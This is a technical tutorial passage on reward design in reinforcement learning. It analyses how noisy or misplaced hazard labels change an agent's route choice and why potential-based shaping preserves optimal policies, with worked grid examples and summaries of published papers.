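In the grid with only the short and long routes, suppose the detector misses severe cells on 30% of visits. The effective penalty is then 0.7p, so the threshold for p from the start cell rises from 1.47 to about 2.09. If the detector caught severe cells on only 10% of visits, the threshold would be 14.7.

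Larger penalties make up for misses only while false alarms are rare. Suppose the detector also flags each safe cell except the goal with probability q. The long, safe route enters seven such cells and the short route only one, so false alarms reduce the long route's expected discounted return by 5.22qp and the short route's by 1.00qp. The threshold becomes 2.51/(1.71 − 4.22q) if the detector never misses a hazard, and 2.51/(1.20 − 4.22q) if it misses 30%.

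| False alarms on safe cells | Threshold with no misses | Threshold with 30% misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.47 | 2.09 |
| 5% | 1.67 | 2.54 |
| 10% | 1.95 | 3.23 |
| 20% | 2.89 | 7.09 |
| 30% | 5.64 | none |

In the last row, with 30% misses, the long route has more expected penalties than the short one, so raising p pushes the agent towards the hazards. Even before that point, with 20% false alarms and a penalty of 7.09, the long route returns −2.6, so an agent that could stand still without penalty would never set out.

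False alarms act like a penalty on every step, so they have the effects on long routes and fatal hazards described earlier. Even if a detector has a low error rate on each cell, its false alarms can add up over a long safe route and make it look dangerous.

When the detector confuses the mild and severe classes, the two effective penalties move closer together. If the penalties are 0.2 and 5, equal to the true damage, and the detector swaps the classes on 10% of visits, the effective mild penalty is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.68. This is just above the limit of 0.66, so the agent abandons the middle route. With penalties of 0.2 and 2, the agent would still take the correct route with swaps on up to 25% of visits. Setting penalties equal to the true damage can be the worse choice when labels are unreliable, because mild cells sometimes receive the large severe penalty.

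#### Correcting for known error rates

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, show how to undo such errors when the confusion matrix C is known. If R lists the true rewards for each class, the agent trains on C⁻¹R instead, and its average reward in each class then equals the true reward. For a detector that swaps the grid's two classes 10% of the time, true penalties of 0.2 for mild hazards and 5 for severe ones become a bonus of 0.4 on the mild label and a penalty of 5.6 on the severe label. The bonus offsets the occasions when a mild cell receives the severe penalty. It becomes dangerous if the detector is more accurate than the designer thinks, because the agent can then earn reward by entering mild hazards.

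The correction also makes individual rewards more variable, which slows learning. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of training samples needed, and this bound grows with 1/det(C)², where det(C) is the matrix's determinant. If two classes are swapped 10% of the time, this factor is about 1.6, and at 40% it is 25. At 50% the label carries no information, so no correction exists.

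They tested the method on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 per step for at most 200 steps. They randomly changed some of these rewards to −1. At a noise level of 0.7, a DQN agent trained on the noisy rewards scored 17 on average. It scored 186 with the correction, and 189 when the correction used error rates estimated during training.

The collapse to 17 probably reflects a change in the optimal policy as well as slow learning. When more than half of the rewards flip, the average reward per step is negative, so the best policy under those rewards is to drop the pole at once. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion-matrix model to continuous rewards by dividing their range into equal intervals, and notes that such errors can also change the optimal policy when rewards are continuous.

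Results on Atari games were more mixed. The correction raised the score in Phoenix from 127 to 4,970 at the 0.7 noise level, but the version with estimated error rates lowered the score in Seaquest from 409 to 262 at the 0.3 level.

The method estimates the error rates by taking a majority vote over repeated rewards for the same state and action. This is a serious limitation for hazards because the agent has to enter a hazard many times to collect those rewards. Voting also assumes that the correct label is the most common one.

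#### Errors that stay in place

Many detectors fail on the same cell every time, perhaps because of its lighting or an unusual surface, and these errors don't average out. Suppose each severe cell on the short route has a 30% chance of being permanently unlabelled. Both cells are labelled in 49% of cases, and the threshold is then the usual 1.47. In 42% of cases only one is labelled, and the threshold rises to 2.79 or 3.10, depending on which. In the remaining 9% neither is labelled, and no penalty keeps the agent off the short route.

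A penalty of 2.1 is always enough if the detector's errors change from visit to visit, but if the errors stay in place, it fails to protect the agent in about half of all grids, even with the same detector accuracy. A designer therefore needs to know both how common errors are and whether they recur in the same places.

Language models that write reward functions can introduce another kind of fixed error. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write extra rewards for grid tasks, including one where the agent must get past lava to reach a goal. At the end of training, agents reached the goal in 64.4% of episodes without added rewards, but in 38.2% with rewards from a single request to the model. Up to three rounds of revision raised the success rate only to 54.4%. Each figure is an average over ten runs that varied widely.

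An audit of the generated functions across several tasks found two recurring faults. Some functions rewarded the agent for ordinary movement, so it could get more reward by wandering than by finishing the task. Others attached rewards to the wrong events because the model misunderstood the environment, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Either fault could explain the drop on the lava task, but the success rates alone can't show which did.

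### Boundaries in the wrong place

Designers often label a margin around a hazard as well as the hazard itself, to allow for sensor error or to warn the agent early. In open ground, this adds a short detour. Where the only safe passage runs close to a hazard, the margin can cover the passage.

Suppose the long route passes through a narrow corridor on moves 3, 4 and 5, and a one-cell margin puts the "danger" label on all three cells. They have a combined discount weight of 2.20, so the agent now compares

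Short route: 7.29 − 1.71p

Long route: 4.78 − 2.20p

The short route has the higher return at every penalty p, and the difference grows as p rises. At p = 5, the true damage of a severe cell, the short route returns −1.26 and the long route −6.19. The agent therefore crosses two severe hazards to avoid three harmless cells. If it could stay in place for a reward of 0, it would do so once p exceeded 4.26.

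Giving the margin its own class solves this if its penalty is small. With p = 5 on the hazards, the agent takes the corridor as long as the margin penalty is less than about 2.75 per cell. The buffer zones in the sprinkler task described earlier work this way. A buffer penalty can still make the agent avoid a passage if getting through takes many steps in the buffer.

A label that covers only part of the hazard leaves the rest unpenalized. If it covers only the second severe cell on the short route, the threshold rises from 1.47 to 3.10. A detector that always misses the first cell has the same effect.

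### Hazards with no label

A direct penalty has no effect on a hazard that the designer forgot. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) illustrates this with a robot that has to reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. The designer chooses rewards for these terrains on a training map of 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map also contains 5% lava, which the designer never considered, so the robot may drive straight through it.

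Their solution treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. Each terrain has a weight in the reward, and the method asks how likely the designer would have been to write these weights if some other set w were the true one. It assumes that

P(written weights | w) ∝ exp(β × G_w),

where G_w is the return, measured with w, of the behaviour that the written weights produce on the training map. The number β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards.

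Since the training map has no lava, w's weight on lava doesn't affect G_w. A reward that heavily penalizes lava explains the designer's choice as well as one that ignores it, so both remain plausible. The robot draws a sample of plausible weights and scores each cell on a path by the lowest reward any of them gives it. Some of these weights may penalize lava heavily, so the robot goes around it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes the aim as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the plausible weights.

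Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that when the robot could recognise lava as a separate kind of terrain, it entered lava less often with their method than when it took the written reward literally. Their method also reduced lava entries when the robot had no lava category and the designer's reward was a linear function of 50 raw sensor values.

The method did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no lava class, so it labelled each lava cell as one of these three, and at least one was fairly likely to be labelled "target". A target was worth 1 and dirt 0.1, so this mistake made a hazard the most attractive cell nearby. The raw sensor values contained signs of something unfamiliar, but the classifier discarded them before the robot planned its path. A detector with an "unknown" class would keep some of that information.

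The drawback of such caution is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, whether harmful or not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they suggest asking the designer about new terrain.

Rewards that leave something out also did badly in experiments by Pan and colleagues. Besides the four weighting errors, they tested five rewards that measured the wrong thing or covered only part of the task, and the intended reward fell in four of the five cases. In one, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed, and had seen no need to penalise waiting. Agents with large networks learned to stop their own cars on the ramp. This kept highway traffic flowing freely and raised the average speed, but the passengers in the stopped cars made no progress.

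A more recent approach trains the agent to perform well under the worst reward function within a chosen distance of the one the designer wrote. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions within that distance differ only by a potential-based term and so rank all policies identically. Their method removes these duplicates so that training concentrates on reward functions that would change the agent's behaviour.

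They tested it on simulated robots whose training rewards included random shifts that could reward walking backwards. On a two-legged walker, an existing robust method scored 2,862 without shifts and the new one scored 3,386. Under the largest shifts, the scores fell to −260 and −188, and neither method kept the robot walking forwards usefully. Planning for the worst case helps when the true reward is close to the written one, but forgetting a severe hazard can make the two very different.

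### When coarse labels do no harm

Labels affect the agent's choice only through the differences they make between routes. Call a route overcharged if its discounted penalties exceed the true damage, and undercharged if they fall short. The labels leave the best route ahead of a rival whenever

true lead > overcharge on the best route + undercharge on the rival.

With penalties of 0.2 and 2, the middle route's true lead over the short one is 6.82. The labels make the short route's penalty too small by 3 per cell, or 5.13 in total, while the middle route's penalty is correct, so the middle route still leads by 1.69. With penalties of 1 and 2, the labels make the middle route's penalty too large by 1.37. Its true lead over the long route is only 0.78, so it falls behind the long route.

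A designer who doesn't know the routes can use a cruder version. Suppose every penalty is within δ of its correct value, and no policy's discounted count of hazard entries exceeds N. Then the labels can't change which policy is best if its true return exceeds every other policy's by more than 2δN. If the lead is smaller, the agent may choose a different policy, but it loses at most 2δN of true return.

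Coarse labels are therefore harmless when the states that share a label do similar damage. If mild cells do between 0.1 and 0.3 damage and severe cells do between 3 and 7, the middle route is best across both ranges, and penalties of 0.2 and 5 select it. Clipping is harmless in the Atari game Pong because every reward in that game is already between -1 and 1.

A label can also merge very different harms without affecting the agent's choice, if the agent should avoid all of them anyway. Suppose each mild cell did 1 damage instead of 0.2. The long route would then be the best of the three, and the agent would choose it under a single "danger" label with any penalty above 1.47, even though severe cells are five times as harmful as mild ones.

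These comparisons have to include every policy the agent might find, and a better learner finds more of them. Pan and colleagues underpenalized lane changes in a traffic task. The faulty weight did little harm while the networks were small, but beyond a certain size, the agents switched to a different way of driving and the intended reward dropped sharply.

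## The potential-based shaping theorem

A direct penalty changes how routes compare, so a labeling error can change which route the agent takes. Potential-based shaping adds F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, which does not affect how routes compare. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a policy is optimal for the shaped reward R + F exactly when it is optimal for the base reward R.

This holds for every base reward, every set of transition probabilities and every bounded potential, as long as γ is below 1. A potential over finitely many states is always bounded. If episodes end, the potential must also be zero at every terminal state.

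Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse, that no other form of added reward preserves optimal policies in every task. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a result similar to the invariance half of the theorem in 1975, so the converse was the newer contribution.

### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The return multiplies each move's shaping reward by γ once for every earlier move, so the first three moves contribute:

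γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The potential of s₁ appears with a plus sign when the agent arrives there and with a minus sign when it leaves, both times with the weight γ. The two terms cancel, and the same happens at every state between the start and the end. After T moves, the discounted total is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In a task that never ends, γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero because γ^T shrinks towards zero while Φ stays bounded. In an episode that ends, the term is zero because the terminal state has a potential of zero. In both cases, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on the start state, which the policy can't affect, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same constant. This also holds on average when outcomes are random, because the total is the same for every trajectory from s₀.

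In the grid with only the short and long routes, let the start have a potential of 3, each hazard cell −5, and every other cell, including the goal, 0. The short route then earns these shaping rewards:

| Move | Φ before | Φ after | F | Weight | Discounted F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | −5 | −4.5 | 0.9 | −4.05 |
| 3 | −5 | −5 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.405 |
| 4 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 0.729 | 3.645 |

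The last column adds up to −3. On the long route, the agent loses 3 on the first move and nothing after that, so the total is also −3. The short route's return falls from 7.29 to 4.29 and the long route's from 4.78 to 1.78, so the short route is still ahead by 2.51. A direct penalty of 5 on the same two cells would have reduced the short route's return by 8.55 and left the long route's unchanged.

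The same cancellation applies when the agent dies. In the lava grid from *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, the start has a potential of −1 and both the goal and the lava are terminal. An episode that ends at the goal and one that ends in lava therefore both receive a discounted shaping total of 1, so their returns differ only in the base reward.

### What shaping does to the value of an action

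Many learning algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Since a trajectory that begins at s receives −Φ(s) in total, shaping changes these values to

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Klassen's slides derive this from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the values available one step later:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s', a')].

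Here E is the average over possible next states s', and the maximum is over the next action a'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the average:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max(Q(s', a') − Φ(s'))].

Q − Φ therefore satisfies the Bellman equation for the task with reward R + F. With discounting, that equation has only one solution, so Q − Φ is the shaped task's Q'.

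Potential-based shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays the best. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, point out that this is no longer true if the potential also depends on the action. The agent then has to add Φ(s, a) back to each value before it compares actions. A designer who labels actions rather than states as dangerous needs this correction.

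The relation between shaped and unshaped values holds for every policy, not only optimal ones, so shaping also preserves how far each policy falls short of the best. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the optimum in the shaped task also falls 0.1 short in the original. This matters because training rarely produces an exactly optimal policy. However, shaping can change the ratio between two policies' returns. The long route's return is 66% of the short route's before shaping and 42% after, although the difference is 2.51 both times.

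Klassen's slides also consider using the optimal value of each state as its potential. In every state, the best action then has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative value, so the agent can choose well without looking beyond its next move. A designer who knew the optimal values wouldn't need to train an agent, but can use a rough estimate of them as the potential.

That advice can point towards hazards if the base reward leaves out their harm. On the short route, the optimal value is 7.29 at the start, 9 in the first hazard cell and 10 in the second. A potential built from these values would be higher in the hazard cells than anywhere else on the way to the goal.

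### Why the bicycle went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded their agent for approaching the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, so each circle it rode increased its total reward.

No potential could have produced this reward. An agent that completes a lap returns to the potential it started from, so without discounting, potential-based rewards add up to zero over the lap.

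The simplified version in Klassen's slides has a few states in a row, and the fix is to give each state a potential 3 higher than the one before it. A step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses an extra 3. Each move also has a reward of −1, so going forward and back earns a total of 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping.

Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives a similar example with a robot footballer. The designer adds a reward for reaching the ball, and the robot vibrates against the ball to touch it again and again without trying to score. With a potential that is higher when the robot has the ball, it would lose the bonus each time it let go. (Parr's lecture slides blame the bicycle's circles on an added reward for balancing, but Randløv and Alstrøm's own account blames the reward for driving towards the goal.)

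With discounting, the formula above gives a loop of n moves that starts and ends in state s a shaping total of −(1 − γ^n)Φ(s), which is positive when Φ(s) is negative. For example, stepping out of a hazard cell with a potential of −5 and back into it gives a shaping total of 0.95 when γ is 0.9. However, Wiewiora (2003) writes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that no cycle yields a net benefit from the shaping.

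The agent still can't gain from this, because its discounted shaping rewards from that cell onwards add up to 5 whatever it does. If it makes the loop first, it receives 0.95 from the loop, and the 5 it can still collect two moves later is worth 4.05 now. The total is still 5, so the loop only brings part of the reward forward.

### Why no other form is always safe

Conversely, for any added reward F that is not potential-based, there are some transition probabilities and some base reward for which adding F changes the optimal policy. That task depends on F and need not be the designer's own, where F may leave the optimal policy unchanged. The abstract by Ng, Harada and Russell includes this qualification, that other transformations may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made".

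A direct penalty of 1 in the two-route grid isn't potential-based, yet an agent at the start still takes the short route, because the penalty would have to exceed 1.47 to change its choice. If the goal were worth 5 instead of 10, the threshold would be 0.73 and the same penalty would make the agent take the long route. A designer can safely use other forms of guidance if they know the task well enough to make this calculation, but otherwise can rely only on the potential-based form.

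The original proof assumed that the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, so that any state might follow any other. Designers usually know more. They may know that the agent moves one cell at a time on a grid, and be unsure only about where the walls are. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved in *Calculus on MDPs* that in many cases this partial knowledge doesn't make other shaping rewards safe.

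The proof needs only one condition on the possible moves. Whenever a state can lead to two different next states, two different actions must be able to lead to them, so that the agent might be able to choose between them. A grid with unknown walls meets this condition. For such tasks, rewards derived from bounded potentials are still the only added rewards that leave the optimal policies unchanged in every case. If the designer knows more about the environment, other transformations can also leave them unchanged.

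The converse covers only shaping terms that do not depend on the base reward R. Doubling every reward also preserves the optimal policies, but this means adding R itself, which differs from task to task. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* mistakenly list such scaling as a special case of the theorem, although R is not usually a difference of potentials.

### A test with two paths

The formula γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) contains only the first state, the last state and the number of moves. This gives a test that anyone can apply to a proposed shaping reward:

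If two paths have the same start, the same end and the same number of moves but different discounted shaping totals, the shaping reward is not potential-based.

Jenner and colleagues call a reward that passes for all such pairs "finitely conservative", after conservative forces in physics such as gravity. The energy needed to lift an object depends on its starting and ending heights, but not on the path between them.

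Suppose an agent can get from cell A to cell B in two moves, either through a hazard h or through a safe cell c. With a potential, the shaping total through the hazard is

γΦ(h) − Φ(A) + γ(γΦ(B) − Φ(h)) = γ²Φ(B) − Φ(A).

The hazard's potential cancels, and the path through the safe cell c gives the same result. With a direct penalty p on entering h, the totals are −p through h and 0 through c. Because these totals differ, no choice of Φ can reproduce the penalty.

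The failure also shows how the penalty can change the optimal policy. If the path through h is better by p/2 under the base reward, the agent goes through h when there is no penalty and around it when there is one. A designer who wants the agent to avoid h wants this change. Since a direct hazard penalty is meant to treat such paths differently, it can't in general be potential-based.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) deliberately changes the optimal policy. It penalizes the agent for being near obstacles as well as for hitting them, so that the optimal path keeps its distance instead of nearly touching them. The paper calls this penalty a reward augmentation to distinguish it from potential-based shaping. The two are easy to confuse because the penalty comes from an "artificial potential field" and is written as Φ. But the penalty at each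 step is Φ itself, not a difference between two values of Φ, so the theorem does not guarantee that the original optimal policy stays optimal.

A penalty passes the test only if it doesn't separate any such paths. For example, subtracting 1 from the reward on every move passes in a task that never ends. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 10 in every state has exactly this effect, since 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. A penalty that applies only in some states usually separates at least two such paths.

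The test must be stricter when paths never meet again. If the agent must choose between a safe branch and a hazardous one, and the branches share no later state, there are no two paths with the same end to compare. A penalty on the hazardous branch then passes the test, even though it can change the agent's choice. The stricter test compares complete trajectories, including those that end in different terminal states, and requires all those from the same start to have the same total. A penalty for dying fails this test because the agent receives it only on trajectories that end in death.

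Jenner and colleagues also showed that passing the two-path test is enough if the agent can stay put in some state and reach every other state from there within a fixed number of moves, and if the shaping rewards are bounded. Their proof constructs the potential from the shaping totals along shortest paths, so a designer can recover Φ from a reward whose origin is unknown.

In some environments, the designer only has to compare paths of two moves. This is enough if, after any two different moves from the same state, the agent can reach a common state with its next move. A grid without terminal states meets this condition if the agent can undo every move, because both paths can return to the starting state. A short program could then check every pair of two-move paths.

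### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora found another way to understand potential-based shaping. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimates for Q(s, a), which the designer has to fill with some initial values. After each move, it adjusts the estimate for the action just taken by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward received. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but adds Φ(s) to its initial estimates for every action in state s. If both have the same experiences, every adjustment they make is identical.

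Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the shaped learner's estimates all start at 0, and a hazard cell has a potential of −5. An agent moves into it from a safe cell with a potential of 0 and receives no base reward. The shaped learner receives 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, so its error is −4.5. The other learner receives 0, but its best estimate for the hazard cell is −5, which discounts to −4.5 over one step, so its error is the same.

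The general proof repeats this step. The terms γΦ(s') and −Φ(s) appear in the shaped learner's reward and in the other learner's estimates. Since Φ(s') is the same for every next action, it can be moved outside the maximum, which shows that the two errors are equal. So if the learners have made identical adjustments up to some point, their next adjustment is also identical.

Their estimates still differ by Φ(s), the same amount for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses actions using only the differences between actions' estimates therefore gives both learners the same probabilities. Such rules include always choosing the best action, choosing it most of the time and otherwise acting at random, and softmax, which gives better actions a higher probability. The equivalence also holds for Sarsa, which Randløv and Alstrøm used, and for related methods.

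A rule that depends on the absolute size of the estimates could break the equivalence. The result is most useful when the algorithm stores a separate estimate for each state and action, because the designer can then initialize the table with the potential. With continuous states, the designer would need to initialize a whole function to the right values. A potential might also contain information that the agent's state description leaves out. Wiewiora thought that shaping might still offer a benefit in these cases, and left their analysis to future work.

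In tabular learning, the equivalence explains why a bad potential does no permanent harm. It acts as a bad first guess, which the algorithm corrects as long as the agent keeps trying every action. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that the correction may take a very long time, because the theorem concerns which policies are optimal and not how fast an agent finds them.

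### What the potential can be

The proof does not require Φ to be accurate. The potentials between the start and the end cancel whatever their values, so a designer could assign them at random or give the safest cells the lowest numbers. This is useful when the potential comes from an unreliable source. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images and text to help produce the potential, and notes that the optimal policies stay the same whether or not the potential is correct.

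Φ doesn't have to be smooth either. It can jump from 0 to −5 between neighbouring cells, as it does in the two-route grid, and the agent recovers the loss when it leaves. Φ can also be coarse. Ten thousand states can share one value, and moves between them earn a shaping reward of −(1 − γ)Φ, which cancels along with the other shaping terms.

For the same reason, even a perfectly accurate potential can't make the agent avoid a hazard that the base reward leaves out. With a potential of −1,000 in both hazard cells, the agent loses 900 on entering the first one but recovers this on later moves, so the short route's return is still 2.51 higher.

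## Category labels used as a potential

Suppose the designer of the example grid has a single "danger" label and gives every labelled cell a potential of −p instead of subtracting a penalty. All other cells, including the start and the goal, have a potential of 0.

### Entering, staying and leaving

With γ = 0.9, the agent collects these shaping rewards on the short route:

| Move | What the agent does | F | Weight | Discounted F |
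|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves between safe cells | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | enters the first hazard cell | −0.9p | 0.9 | −0.81p |
| 3 | moves to the second hazard cell | +0.1p | 0.81 | +0.081p |
| 4 | leaves for the goal | +p | 0.729 | +0.729p |

The last column adds up to zero, so the short route still returns 7.29. A direct penalty of p would lower its return by 1.71p.

The shaping reward subtracts γp each time the agent arrives in a labelled cell and adds p on the next move. On move 3 the agent moves from one hazard cell to another, so both terms apply and the shaping reward is p − γp = 0.1p. After discounting, the amount added for each cell equals the amount subtracted.

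### Crude and mistaken labels

Since each cell's charge and refund depend only on that cell's own potential, different labels can have different levels. With potentials of 0 for "safe", −1 for "caution" and −5 for "danger", the shaping rewards are:

| Move from | To safe | To caution | To danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Caution | +1 | +0.1 | −3.5 |
| Danger | +5 | +4.1 | +0.5 |

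The rows differ because each one includes the refund for the cell the agent leaves.

Any other three potential values would also leave the optimal policies unchanged. A designer can number the classes 0, 1 and 2 and use the negatives as potentials, although direct penalties with the same spacing can make the wrong route optimal. The theorem holds for any fixed table of labels, even if the labels are wrong.

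Penalties from misplaced labels therefore cancel too. If the detector always misses the first severe cell, the agent loses 0.729p on entering the second and gains 0.729p on leaving it, after discounting. If a safety margin puts the "danger" label on the narrow corridor of the long route, the agent also regains the penalties it receives there. With a direct penalty, that margin made the agent prefer crossing the real hazards at every penalty size.

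If a detector's reading of a cell changes from visit to visit, each penalty still cancels exactly as long as the program saves the reading it took on arrival and reuses it to compute the offsetting reward when the agent leaves. If the program takes a fresh reading instead, the agent may receive the penalty for "danger" and the offsetting reward for "safe". As with direct penalties, these mismatches average out if the errors depend only on the cell and the agent can't foresee them, though the individual rewards become noisier.

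*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* deliberately relies on the tolerance of potential-based shaping for mistakes. A small model compares pairs of camera images and picks the one that shows more progress towards the goal, and a neural network learns a potential from these choices. The paper accepts less accurate choices on the grounds that they only reduce the gain in learning speed. But a misleading potential can also make learning slower than it would be without shaping.

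### Good and bad optima survive alike

The next table compares a direct penalty of 2 with a potential of −2 on all four hazard cells. In the first three rows, the base reward already deducts the true damage of 5 for each severe cell and 0.2 for each mild one. In the last three rows, the base reward includes only the reward of 10 at the goal.

| Base reward | Added reward | Short route | Middle route | Long route | Agent takes |
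|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With damage | none | −1.26 | 5.56 | 4.78 | Middle |
| With damage | direct penalty | −4.68 | 2.14 | 4.78 | Long |
| With damage | potential | −1.26 | 5.56 | 4.78 | Middle |
| Without damage | none | 7.29 | 5.90 | 4.78 | Short |
| Without damage | direct penalty | 3.87 | 2.48 | 4.78 | Long |
| Without damage | potential | 7.29 | 5.90 | 4.78 | Short |

When the base reward includes the damage, a potential is a better choice than a direct penalty. With the potential, the agent still takes the middle route, which is the best of the three, even though the label doesn't distinguish a cell that does 0.2 damage from one that does 5. A direct penalty larger than 0.46, even if meant only as an early warning, would make the agent give up this route.

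When the base reward leaves the damage out, the potential gives no protection against it. A designer who sees the trained agent walk through severe hazards might raise p. With a direct penalty, raising p above 1.47 would have worked, but with a potential the short route keeps its lead of 1.39 over the middle one however large p is.

### What the agent loses with coarse levels

Coarse labels give the agent less guidance while it learns. Suppose a hazard zone is five cells wide, each cell has a potential of −5, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent in the middle gets 0.5 for moving to either side, so the shaping reward gives it no information about the way out. If the potentials were −5, −6, −7, −6 and −5, the agent would gain 1.6 for its first move outwards from the middle and lose 0.3 for moving from a −6 cell back to the middle.

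The same is true on safe ground, where every move between cells gives zero until the agent crosses the boundary. It then loses 4.5 in one move, perhaps between two cells that are almost equally dangerous. For a fatal hazard, this signal comes too late to save the agent in that episode. A "caution" ring around the hazard would give a smaller signal one cell earlier. Because the ring is part of a potential, it can't make the agent avoid a useful passage once the agent has learned the task.

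*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) reports a similar difficulty with useful states. Okudo and Yamada collected subgoals from people, such as points an agent should pass on its way through several rooms. Giving a high potential only to the subgoals did not work well, probably because the agent gains reward on reaching a subgoal and loses it on the next move. In their own method, the potential rises by a fixed amount with each subgoal reached and stays at the new level. Because this potential depends on the agent's history, they extend the proof of policy invariance to cover it.

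#### A small reward for staying

With γ below 1, the agent gets a shaping reward of (1 − γ)p for every move that keeps it inside the hazard. At p = 5, this is 0.5 per move if γ is 0.9 and 0.05 if γ is 0.99. Like the loop out of a hazard cell and back, these moves bring the agent no gain in the long run, but a learner that has not yet found the exit still gets a positive reward for wandering in the hazard.

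Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions that rule this out. If ordinary moves have no base reward and the learner's estimates start at zero, the shaping reward should be positive for a move to a higher potential, negative for a move to a lower one, and not positive for a move between equal potentials. The hazard potential breaks only the last condition.

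One suggestion is to add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. In the example grid, adding p gives hazard cells a potential of 0 and safe cells a potential of p. Each move between hazard cells then gives a shaping reward of 0, entering a hazard gives −p, leaving one gives 0.9p, and each move between safe cells gives −0.1p. The shaping total is −p for every route, so the optimal policies stay the same.

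The drawback is that the goal's potential must stay at zero. An agent that reaches the goal from a safe cell receives 10 − p on that move, while one arriving from a hazard cell receives the full 10. If p is greater than 10, the final move of a safe route has a negative reward, so a learner that considers only immediate reward would undervalue it. Müller and Kudenko warn of this problem with terminal states.

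The constant contains no information about the task, but it can determine whether learning succeeds in practice. In one grid, Müller and Kudenko combined three initial values for the estimates with three constants, using a potential that encoded the agent's exact distance from the goal. Only the combinations that matched according to their formula led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

#### An advantage of large steps

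Coarse levels have one advantage over smooth ones. Suppose a potential falls gradually towards a hazard, and a move takes the agent from −5 to −5.1. The shaping reward is 0.9 × (−5.1) + 5 = +0.41, so the agent gains reward for moving closer. Müller and Kudenko show that with a negative potential this happens whenever the drop is smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the size of the present potential. (Their final inequality has its sign reversed, but their description of small drops is correct.)

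With labels, the designer can penalize every move to a worse level by making each level's potential more than 1/γ times as large in magnitude as the one before, or about 11% larger when γ is 0.9. Few three-class scales would break this rule. Equal steps of 1 also work at first, but with the same γ, a move from −9 to −10 gives a shaping reward of zero, and a move from −10 to −11 gives +0.1. Müller and Kudenko recommend potentials that grow exponentially, which keep the ratio between successive levels constant.

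### Levels computed from a simplified model

A designer can also compute the levels, as Marthi proposed in *Automatic Shaping and Decomposition of Reward Functions* (2007). The agent spends some episodes collecting data for a simplified model whose states are groups of real states. The algorithm then solves this model and uses each group's value as the potential of every real state in it. Many states still share a potential, as they do with category labels, but the computed levels reflect how much reward the agent can expect from each group, while hand-set danger levels contain no information about where the goal is.

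Grześ and Kudenko, in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning* (2010), do without the model. Their agent divides the range of each state variable into narrow intervals to learn its policy and into wide ones to learn the potential, and it learns both at the same time. Whenever it receives a reward or crosses from group z into group z', it moves the value V(z) towards

r + γ^t V(z'),

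where r is the reward and t is the number of moves since the last such update. Since all group values start at zero, the potential can't warn the agent about a hazard until the agent has lost reward there. A hand-set label is available before the first accident.

#### Rooms as groups

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) tested potentials computed from groups of states, using grids with four and eight rooms. The simplified model has one state for each region and actions for moving between connected regions. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise.

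If moves between rooms always succeed and γ is 0.9, the room next to the goal has a value of 1, the one before it 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. An agent in the 0.81 room loses 0.081 for each move inside the room. It loses nothing for stepping through the door to the 0.9 room, because 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. Stepping back from the 0.9 room to the 0.81 room loses it 0.171. The potential therefore distinguishes the right door from the wrong one, but the agent has to find the door by trial and error.

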